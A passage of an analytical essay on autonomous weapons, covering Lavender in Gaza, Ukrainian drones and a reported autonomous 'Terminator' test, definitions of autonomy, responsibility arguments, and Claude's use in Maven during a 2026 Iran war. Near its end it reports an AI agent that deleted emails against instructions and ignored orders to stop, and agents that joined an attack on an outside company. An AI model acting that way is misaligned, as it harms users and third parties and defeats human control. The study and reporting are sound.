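Longreads (2024) quotes one of the officers as saying that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" when approving targets. He said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. Yet officers knew that the tool was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, CNN's John reported in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*.

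At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 the software had wrongly marked. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking that a target is male would catch few of the errors, because a man the software had mistaken for a militant would pass.

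Other reported practices made each mistake deadlier. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike them at home at night with their families, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the investigation's author. Dawn reported the officers' claim that the rules permitted killing 15 to 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative. Such a fixed allowance would have replaced much of the case-by-case judgement that proportionality requires.

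The Israeli army (IDF) rejects most of this. In its reply to *The Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require them to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike individually.

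These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The IDF's reply mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, and soldiers can break a rule or follow it only in form while it remains in force. The reply gives no review time or error rate that outsiders could compare with the officers' figures. According to CNN, the army did not dispute that the tool exists, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds no apparent denial that the army uses digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The factual dispute is whether the software judged who was a militant or only organised evidence for analysts to judge.

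RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The many press reports on Lavender add little independent support, since most of them repeat the accounts of the same six officers. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and approximations.

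According to the officers, people set the category, the software found the individuals, and an officer could veto each attack but had little basis for doing so. The weapon could be an ordinary guided bomb that a pilot aimed at a specific house. An officer's approval would probably keep such an attack outside paragraph 25 of the Group of Governmental Experts' text. But in substance, the attack would resemble the order to strike any armed person in a square kilometre, with a brief human check added before the shot.

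### How a drone follows a target that its pilot has marked

Pilots in Ukraine steer small attack drones using live video from onboard cameras. The radio link often fails just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings or nears a jammer. Terminal guidance is meant to keep the drone on target after the link fails.

The pilot finds a target on the video and places a marker on it. The drone's computer stores what that patch of the image looks like, searches for the same patch in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre of the view. If the link to the pilot then fails, the drone carries on alone. A basic tracker can do this without identifying the object, so it follows a soldier, a truck or a tree stump in the same way. The pilot has already identified the target and decided that it is worth attacking.

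Such a drone is therefore semi-autonomous, but the pilot can call off the attack only while the link lasts. If a soldier raises his hands to surrender two seconds after the link fails, no one can stop the drone. The tracker may also switch from one man to another if they cross paths. These are serious flaws in how the drone carries out a person's choice, but they are different from giving a machine a category of targets and letting it choose whom to attack.

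CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes drones that appeal to armies because they need less manual control, less operator skill and a less stable radio link, and hit their targets several times as often as manually flown ones.

A drone that searches for people by itself needs additional software to label what the camera sees, for example as "person" or "truck", and a rule that specifies which labels to attack, the minimum confidence score, and where the drone may search. No operator has seen the particular person before the drone begins its attack. Much of the hardware can be the same as on a drone whose pilot marks the target, and the final dive looks identical from the ground, so anyone who films a strike or finds the wreckage will struggle to tell whether a pilot or the software selected the victim.

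### The "Terminator" test

The most specific claim that drones have searched for and killed people by themselves in Ukraine became public in June 2026. It comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described a single test to *New Scientist*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and ten drones cut their communications, searched with onboard AI, and struck without human input.

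The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that the drones flew to the front line and then switched on a "Terminator" mode, in which they were supposed to find and attack any target in a set area. Pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The developers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

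If this is accurate, people chose the area, the drones picked the individuals, and nobody could veto an attack. The category was even broader than "armed people", since "any target" would have meant whatever the detector had learned to recognise. The drones could have attacked a civilian or a Ukrainian soldier in the area if the software had classed them as a target.

The evidence is weak, though. Nobody reports having watched the drones attack, and near Chasiv Yar artillery, mines or piloted drones could have killed the two soldiers. Kokhanovskyi supplied the technology and would benefit from a reputation for advanced products, although a story about unsupervised killing could also drive customers away. The details also vary between reports. Toggweiler's *Russische Soldaten von autonomen KI-Drohnen getötet* mentions a destroyed truck as well. Sizov's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український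 ШІ безпілотник* (2026) places the test near Bakhmut during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which fits 2023 better than the middle of 2024. All the reports trace back to the same developer, so they don't corroborate one another.

Kokhanovskyi said of such drones, "It's a test," and added that his side had never put it into practice. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) printed his remarks, made at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, in Lithuanian. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions. The government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets alone, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with terminal guidance, unless it covers only the choice of target.

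Reports that drones have selected people may never be confirmed. A drone that cuts its link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log, as Small Wars Journal notes, so even the army that launched it may not know whom it killed or why. The missing records would also make it hard to investigate an unlawful killing.

### What else is in use in Ukraine and Russia in 2026

Companies are preparing drones that can recognise targets. Sizov reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia firm, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone combat footage from Ukraine to a library for training military AI, and that automatic target recognition is one intended use. He also reports that experts credit newer Ukrainian drones, including the AI-enabled Hornet, with more accurate strikes on Russian forces moving towards the front. These strikes show that AI is helping on the battlefield, but they don't show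 that the Hornet decides whom to hit.

The evidence on Russia is no stronger. AInauten's *The three words that will decide whether robots can kill people*, a summary of a 2026 article, discusses a drone that one country sends into another's industrial city to destroy two propane tanks. It cautions that the Ukrainian account behind the case rests on one side's analysis of wreckage. Even if that account is accurate, the drone was aiming at an object, so the case does not show a Russian drone selecting a person.

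Ground robots have also been used in attacks, but that does not mean they selected the targets. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro* reports that Ukrainian marines used an aerial drone to carry an explosive robot across the Dnipro river, where the robot destroyed a position used by Russian drone operators. The marines were attacking a particular position, and the robot carried a bomb rather than a gun. With a robot that carries a machine gun, as with the Korean sentries, the question would be whether an operator or the software decides to open fire.

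The table is ordered from attacks on a specific target to attacks on a category of targets. The SGR-A1 appears twice because its place depends on which account of it is true.

| Case | Place on the scale | Who picked the individual | Could a person stop it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance, Ukraine | Specific target | The pilot | Yes, until the link failed | Good for the technique in general |
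| SGR-A1, on Samsung's account | Specific target, after the machine had detected a person | The operator | Yes, by not firing | Company statements and a brochure; Boulanin agrees |
| Lavender, on the officers' account | Category, which software turned into a list of individuals | The software, with an officer's approval | Yes, but after a check of about 20 seconds | Six officers; the IDF disputes their account |
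| SGR-A1, if it has an automatic mode | Category: any human in the zone | The gun | Yes, by switching it off in time | Indirect, and Samsung denies it |
| Kargu-2, if it attacked without a link | Category, but the UN panel did not say which | The drone | No | No specific attack documented; STM denies the capability |
| "Terminator" test, Ukraine | Category: any target in a set area | The drones | No | One developer's account, with the deaths inferred afterwards |

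## Can a machine decide to attack in a stronger sense, by its own judgement or will?

A drone that matches a man to the profile "armed person" and attacks him has made a decision of a kind, because the man would have lived if its software had scored him differently. A soldier who shoots the same man has decided in a fuller sense. People use "decide" for both, and for something in between.

*Matching* means working out whether an individual belongs to a category that people have supplied, as the drone does when it compares the man with its profile.

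*Planning* is working out how to reach an outcome that people have set. The drone ordered to stop the river crossing would be planning if it compared several courses of action and chose to destroy the trucks that carry bridge sections. Nobody told it to attack trucks, so destroying them is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that serves the commander's aim.

Armies expect *responsible choice* of a soldier. He has aims of his own, can see that an enemy's helplessness is a reason not to shoot, and can refuse an order. A court can later ask him to account for what he did.

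A machine makes a volitional decision when it chooses a target or aim that no person set. Such a decision could be either planning or responsible choice. The difference matters because a machine could plan very well without having a will in the moral sense.

*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes a database of 284 weapon systems that the researcher Heather Roff compiled from the five largest arms-exporting countries. Most "smart" weapons scored highly for moving by themselves and for identifying targets, but few if any could set goals or plan. Roff already saw a trend towards giving weapons vaguer tasks, which would require more goal-setting and planning. She had no fear of machines with wills of their own, and said nobody expects an aircraft to leave its hangar and go to war by itself.

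### Definitions that set a higher bar

Some governments and scholars reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that do more than match objects to a target profile. The best-known example is a 2017 British Ministry of Defence doctrine, which described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Britain also told the UN talks in 2016 that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what a commander intends and "perhaps more importantly why", and would not merely follow rules within set parameters (quoted in Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Such a weapon would at least have to plan, and "understanding" suggests something more than planning.

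The 2017 doctrine added that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A 2022 doctrine replaced it with less strict wording but made a similar denial about armed autonomous aircraft, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026).

In 2018 China gave the UN talks a list of five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. Such a weapon carries a payload big enough to kill, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, and can't be stopped once it has started. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". It also evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. An old-fashioned landmine fits this description better than a Phalanx gun does, and falls short mainly because it doesn't learn.

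That year China also endorsed a ban on using such weapons. Wyatt points out in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that the list leaves out any weapon an operator can override, and that states are very unlikely to deploy one they cannot switch off. In 2011 the Chinese army had used a much broader definition, which covered any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

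Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition comes from computer science. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its internal states to reach a goal without another agent directly intervening, and that "may also" be able to change its transition rules. It must also identify, select or attack targets by itself, and its users must deploy it to exert physical force.

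A system's internal state is its configuration at a given moment, and its transition rules determine how it moves from one state to the next. For example, a drone might switch from searching to attacking under a rule that requires 90 per cent confidence in a match. The drone changes its internal state when it makes that switch by itself, and it would change a transition rule if it lowered the 90 per cent threshold by itself. A landmine falls outside the definition because it pursues no goal and only reacts to a trigger.

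The definitions classify familiar weapons very differently:

| Definition | Anti-personnel mine | Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Drone attacking any armed person in an area | Drone planning how to stop a river crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK, 2017 | No | No | No | Probably |
| China, 2018 | No | No | Only if it also learns, kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped | The same |

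A stricter definition of autonomy has some advantages. In ordinary speech and in philosophy, autonomy means governing oneself, which neither a mine nor a missile-defence gun does. Armed forces have used both for decades, and a definition that includes them can distract diplomats from what is new. Norway had this concern in 2017, when it distinguished fully autonomous weapons from highly automatic ones already in use within tight limits of space and time. States may also find it easier to give up a weapon that nobody has built yet.

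Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons and found that only the French and Chinese ones mention a weapon's ability to adapt. They consider this a serious omission from the other ten, because adaptation lets a weapon cope with a complicated battlefield but also makes it hard to predict.

They do not defend the British version. They argue that it required cognitive abilities that AI systems lacked and were very unlikely to gain, so it drew attention away from weapons that already existed. That forecast looks less certain now that AI agents can turn a loosely worded instruction into a plan, although philosophers still dispute whether this amounts to understanding. If it does, or if a court or parliament decided that it did, the old British promise would begin to have a practical effect.

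### Denial and built-in illegality

Lundgren and Wood object that a strict definition allows a state to renounce autonomous weapons while acquiring them. Under the 2017 wording, the British army could have bought a drone that hunts for armed people and truthfully said that it owned no autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee had criticised the UK's definition in 2018 as out of step with those of its partners, and the campaign group Article 36 had warned that British pledges could "appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

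Lundgren and Wood go further and suggest that the UK designed the definition for this political purpose. The loophole has the same effect whether or not anyone intended it, but the evidence for intent is weaker. Wyatt finds the same phrase about "higher level intent" in a British definition of 2011, three years before the first UN meeting on these weapons, so officials are unlikely to have invented it for those negotiations.

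Lundgren and Wood's other main objection is that strict definitions can build illegality into the term. They argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in the field would almost certainly fail its legal review and breach Additional Protocol I's ban on weapons with effects that nobody can limit, because no test beforehand could show how it would behave. Defining "autonomous" as having this ability would make autonomous weapons illegal by definition and leave nothing to debate. They raise this objection against Taddeo and Blanchard, who had described their own definition as neutral.

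The charge largely doesn't apply to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. It makes rule-changing optional, and they state that a rule-based system qualifies as autonomous. The definition requires the ability to change internal states, which a system can do by following fixed rules that engineers have tested thoroughly. Lundgren and Wood seem to misread the definition when they treat this ability as going far beyond learning in the field. Taddeo and Blanchard are partly responsible for that reading. Their example of an internal state includes the weights of a neural network, the numbers that change when a network learns, and they later describe their definition as referring to agents that can change their transition rules.

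The objection applies much better to China's list. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful, so a ban limited to such weapons would add little to existing law.

Lundgren and Wood propose starting with a broad definition, much like the US one but limited to machines and worded so that a weapon still counts as autonomous during a temporary malfunction. Lawmakers can then add the features that matter for a particular rule, such as learning in the field or targeting people. This would let a treaty ban weapons that learn during use without implying that all autonomous weapons do so.

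The characterisation that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026 is also easy to meet, since it requires neither understanding nor learning. Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad, because it covers systems that can attack with deadly results, and even a weapon built only to shoot down missiles can kill people with falling debris.

### Do machines only "execute processes"?

Lundgren and Wood also think it should be settled that machines in general never "make decisions" in any sense that matters to philosophy, ethics or law, and only "execute processes". Israel took a similar position at the UN talks in 2018, when its delegate said that people always decide and that lethal autonomous weapons "are decided upon".

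This is a sound description of the law, because legal duties fall on people and no court can try a drone. It also guards against the common error of a commander blaming "the algorithm" for an attack he ordered.

But describing every step in a machine's operation as a process doesn't tell us whether a person chose the target category. The drone at the river executes a process when its planning system compares courses of action and picks the bridge trucks. Its commander may not have thought of trucks, and might have objected if the drone had picked the ferry instead. A chess program also executes a process, yet its programmers often can't predict its next move and would lose to it.

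In a system that learns in use, the rule that links a camera image to an attack can change. Engineers may have written the learning procedure, but after several hours of new data the rule may be one that no person has written, seen or tested. The machine is still executing that rule, but knowing this doesn't help the operator predict whom it will strike.

Lundgren and Wood need more support for their claim that "machines only execute processes" if it is meant to rule out responsible choice. A neuroscientist could describe a soldier's brain as executing processes too. Lundgren and Wood respond that a free agent is a "first mover", someone who starts a chain of events rather than just being a link in it, but they acknowledge that not everyone believes in first movers. Many philosophers hold that a person's choice can be fully caused and still be free, as long as the person can recognise reasons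 and respond to them. On that view, a machine could run on processes and still make responsible choices. The better argument that present weapons cannot make such choices is that an image classifier does not understand what death is or why surrender matters. Lundgren and Wood say in one passage that machines cannot make choices "so far", which is a weaker claim than saying they cannot "ever" do so.

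The dispute makes little practical difference for narrow systems, because hardly anyone thinks a sentry gun has a will. It matters much more for two well-known moral objections to autonomous weapons, which both seem to depend on the machine really choosing.

### Sparrow's responsibility argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft does this for reasons, not because of a malfunction. It may have judged that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the killing would frighten other enemy soldiers. If a pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft does it.

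He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, then considers three candidates for that responsibility.

The programmers might be to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk by using it. An autonomous system also learns from experience and makes choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after they have grown up and left home.

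It seems more natural to hold the commander who sent the aircraft responsible, since officers already take responsibility for artillery shells that go astray. However, the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. Sparrow concludes that at some point it becomes unfair to hold him responsible for choices he could neither control nor foresee.

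The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and that punishment must be something they can suffer. It is hard to imagine what would count as punishing an aircraft. If engineers did build a machine that could suffer in the relevant way, it would matter morally much as a person does, and there would be much less reason to send it to war in place of soldiers.

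Since none of the three can fairly be blamed, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects machines to pass through a similar stage, in which they have enough autonomy to weaken their commanders' responsibility but not enough to be responsible themselves.

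The argument depends heavily on this strong autonomy. If the aircraft only matches people to a profile that its users approved, the attack on the surrendering column has a more ordinary explanation. Someone built, tested or deployed a weapon that could not recognise surrender, and investigators can ask whether that person should have known. If everyone took proper care and a rare fault caused the attack, it was a terrible accident, like a missile veering off course when a fin breaks. Wars have always included deaths that were nobody's fault. Sparrow's case is disturbing because the killing looks like a crime, which it does only because the aircraft had its own reasons for it.

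Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law already deals with commanders who do not control every choice their forces make. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible for war crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. He need not have ordered the crime or predicted its details. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends an unpredictable machine into an area where soldiers are surrendering is at fault for sending it, however freely it then "chooses".

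This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability excuses the commander. It does not fit machines exactly, because the doctrine assumes a subordinate who has committed a crime, and nobody can punish a drone. A prosecutor would do better to charge the commander for his own conduct, such as launching an attack without taking feasible precautions. That charge may also fail if the crime requires intent and the commander was only careless.

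Responsibility is harder to assign when the commander took every reasonable care. If a human subordinate commits a crime that nobody could have foreseen, the subordinate is guilty and the commander is innocent, but if a machine did the same, nobody would be guilty. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This seems fairer than Sparrow allows, since an officer who doesn't want the risk can decline to use the weapon. But it only works if junior officers are truly free to decline.

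The UN drafts assert a similar principle. Under the Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), states, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain accountable at all times, since responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. That would stop a government from blaming the machine, but it doesn't specify which person in the chain a court should blame or show that blaming that person would be fair, which was Sparrow's question.

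### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to find an objection that would hold even if machines never made a mistake. The first of their two arguments is that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes judge wrongly. Machine learning weakens this argument because a trained network doesn't work from a written list, though that doesn't show that its judgements are good.

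The second argument concerns motives. Purves and his colleagues describe a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war against them for a just cause, so he enlists, and he kills only enemy soldiers whom the law allows him to kill. Yet most people think something is wrong with sending him if a better-motivated soldier is available. Purves and his colleagues also describe a sociopath with neither good nor bad motives, who follows the rules of war perfectly but is unmoved by the harm he does.

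Purves and his colleagues extend this argument to machines. Taking a life is serious enough that whoever decides to do it should do so for the right reasons, such as defending innocent people. A machine either can't act for reasons at all or can't act for moral ones. Like the sociopath's, its decision to kill therefore lacks the right reasons, even if it hits only legitimate targets. They think other considerations can outweigh this objection, so using machines could still be right if they killed far fewer civilians than soldiers would.

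A critic can reply that the reasons that matter are those of the person who fires the weapon. Nobody asks whether a bullet has good motives. The same is true of a guided bomb that hits the house its pilot marked, because the pilot's reasons apply to everything the bomb does. The racist and the sociopath trouble us because they are people who choose to kill and could have chosen otherwise. If a machine only executes processes, it does not decide to kill, with or without a motive, so the comparison fails.

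Purves and his colleagues can answer that a commander's good reasons don't make up for the racist's bad ones, because the racist still decides whom to shoot. A machine that selects its own targets also determines who dies, but it is unclear whether that is enough or whether the machine must also choose as a responsible agent does. Their example of the sociopath suggests that they think a lack of moral concern is bad enough, but the sociopath is still a person whom we can expect to care.

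For a narrow system, the critic's reply is stronger. An operator who sends a drone against armed people in a square kilometre has reasons for attacking that category, and the drone adds no motive of its own. But the operator has no reason specific to the man the drone finds. Some people think this wrongs the man, but their argument is about what he is owed as a person and does not depend on the machine having a will.

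Planning systems are a harder case. If the drone at the river attacks a ferry, the commander's reason for stopping the crossing may not justify that attack, and no person has weighed a reason that would. Purves and his colleagues are right that human judgement is missing here. Requiring a person to approve each new target category would supply much of that judgement, whether or not the drone has a mind.

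### Why learning during a mission matters anyway

Most machine learning takes place before the software is used. Engineers train the software, freeze it and test the frozen version. A weapon that learns during a mission keeps adjusting its software after launch. This differs from updating an estimate of a truck's position, which leaves the software's rules unchanged.

Suppose a drone starts with a profile of people carrying rifles and adjusts it after every strike. Most of the armed men it has attacked were wearing dark jackets, so it begins to treat dark jackets as a sign of a target. Nobody tells it which of the dead were fighters, so it counts each strike as a success and the association grows stronger. Six hours later it may attack a man in a dark jacket who is carrying a spade. The drone is still only matching people to a category, without any will or plan, but the category is no longer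 the one its operator approved.

Continued learning undermines the safeguards that depend on knowing the weapon beforehand. A UN research institute's 2017 report, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, said of a weapon that keeps learning, "It is not the same system it was when deployed or verified". The legal review and the operator's judgement about whom the drone would attack were both based on an earlier version. Ten drones that started out identical may also each have learned something different by the end of the day.

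The French government said in 2016 that it expected lethal autonomous weapons to be able to learn, because it thought programming them in advance for every situation was unrealistic, especially in cities. It also accepted that a weapon that learns might select targets independently of its original criteria and would therefore be unpredictable. An army can get part of the benefit of learning more safely by collecting data in the field, retraining the software at base and testing it again before the next mission, but the weapon then adapts more slowly when the enemy changes its camouflage or tactics.

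The Group of Governmental Experts addressed the problem in the December 2025 rolling text. States should ensure that no weapon can "significantly" change its own "mission parameters" unless a person intervenes, and the clause expressly covers changes caused by machine learning during use. States should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Both provisions use "should", so they are recommendations. A separate provision prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires, and using a drone whose profile has drifted far enough could breach it.

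In early 2026, the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded concern about the word "significantly". A small change in a confidence threshold might look insignificant to an engineer but still determine whether a farmer lives. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that the revised draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. People can also disagree about what is material.

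A more basic uncertainty is what counts as a mission parameter. The area, duration and type of target presumably do, but it is less clear whether the clause covers the software's learned picture of what an armed person looks like. The drone that came to associate dark jackets with rifles was still nominally attacking armed people in the area and during the hours its operator had set, so a government could argue that the drone had not changed its mission. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore defends a broader requirement in the draft, that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be adequately predictable and reliable. This requirement would apply to the learned picture whatever the mission parameters were.

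According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye recorded its understanding on 4 September that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. This is reasonable for a drone that dodges a missile or flies around a storm, but the same reading applied to targeting would let the machine do a great deal of planning. A drone authorised to "stop the crossing" could choose trucks, soldiers or the ferry without modifying its parameters, because nobody set narrower ones. The December draft's recommendation to limit the types of target would address this more directly than its clause on learning.

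These provisions remain elements for a possible agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the review conference in November 2026 and that the 128 states will continue talking until 2028. Until they agree on something binding, existing humanitarian law and each state's own reviews set the limits on weapons that learn in the field.

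## What changes when a general-purpose AI model helps choose targets?

A drone that relies on a detector can attack only what its target profile describes. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, an officer can describe an outcome in ordinary words, and the model can work out how to bring it about and name targets that nobody had listed. US forces used such a model in the 2026 war on Iran, although public accounts describe it as advising people, not firing weapons.

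### From a target profile to an outcome

A detector can apply only the labels it was trained on, so one with no label for ferries will never output "ferry" as a target. Engineers can also measure its errors for each label by testing it on pictures that were not in its training data.

A language model learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of text, and further training makes it follow instructions. Software can connect the model to tools, such as a database search. The model reads its goal and writes a search request. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next request. This loop can continue for many steps without a person's involvement.

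Suppose a commander tells such a system to stop the enemy from crossing the river. The model might search for units with bridging equipment, run a detector over last night's drone footage, and read an intercepted message about a ferry. It might then return a list that ranks the bridge trucks above the ferry, though the commander never mentioned a ferry. Working out these steps and targets from the order is planning, whether or not the model has anything like a will.

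Engineers can't test this system as they would test a detector, because there is no fixed list of things it might propose. But the same openness means a language model can use information that a detector would miss, such as a note in the file that a building is now a school.

Armies already give people orders of this kind. Under "mission command", a commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should increasingly command autonomous machines this way, because controlling every action would waste what the machines can do. It answers "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles behind mission command. Mutual trust is an obvious difficulty. A captain who sends a lieutenant to stop a crossing has usually seen how the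 lieutenant handles a village full of civilians, and can ask him afterwards to explain his decisions.

An army could record how much the commander left for the model to decide. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) use the term "goal-specification granularity" for how much of the decision-making a person has fixed when launching the system. They write about civilian hackers, but the idea also applies to weapons that target people. Someone who lays a mine has already built the decision into the device, whereas a hacker who gives a team of AI agents a broad goal leaves them to make the important decisions later, without him. Saito and her colleagues found that existing technical tools for governing AI neither log nor report how much the person fixed. If armies logged it, investigators could tell whether the commander or the model chose the ferry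 as a target.

Limits that people state in words can also fail. Saito and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a user told an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any. The agent lost that instruction when its software compressed a long text to save space. It began deleting emails and ignored repeated orders to stop until the user shut it down. Other agents have also gone well beyond their assigned tasks. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had joined an attack on an outside company's systems. Neither case involved a weapon, but a targeting system that lost the instruction "no ferries" the way the email agent lost its instruction could propose a ferry as a target even though no one had changed the order.

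### Claude and Maven in the war on Iran

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Personnel plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's use in Iran at a Palantir conference on March 12. He said that Maven combined radar signals, images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans of attack, including which munitions to use.

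Maven had reportedly included Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, since 2024. Futurism's *Killer Claude* cites a *Washington Post* report in which unnamed sources said the combined system produced precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranked targets by importance. Stanley also indicated that Anthropic products were in use in operations in Iran when he said in March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The public reports don't establish which of Maven's tasks Claude performed or how often officers followed its suggestions.

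A language model in such a system also depends on the information other software gives it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The detectors may have improved since then, but if they label some lorries as missile launchers, the language model will rank those lorries as targets even if it reasons well.

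In Maven, Claude is part of a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to Scientific American, the model summarises information for the department but "can't pull a trigger". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading model, in an autonomous weapon.

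The difference between a model that lists targets and a weapon that chooses its own is partly procedural. If an army connected the model's list to a launch command and removed the officer's approval, it would have such a weapon. The approval can also weaken while it formally remains, as the Israeli officers said had happened with Lavender. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each approval may have taken longer than that, because many teams could work at once on targets that planners had studied for years. But at that pace, a commander needs a way to know which targets a person has really checked.

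### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images showed that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

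Press accounts mostly blame old information. In March, *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Semafor's unnamed sources blamed people, not AI. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, although comparing old and new satellite pictures would have shown that it had changed. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, described faults in the military's target databases and reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

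In a Bloomberg investigation from September, which Erfan summarises, officials involved in an unreleased internal review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed to the Minab strike. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike therefore goes too far. The staff cuts may matter as much as the software. After 2022 the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and Lawfare argues that Minab was the kind of mistake they were working to prevent.

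Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is plausible that he did not know, since court evidence shows that Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude. For the same reason, Anthropic can't rule out that Claude played a role.

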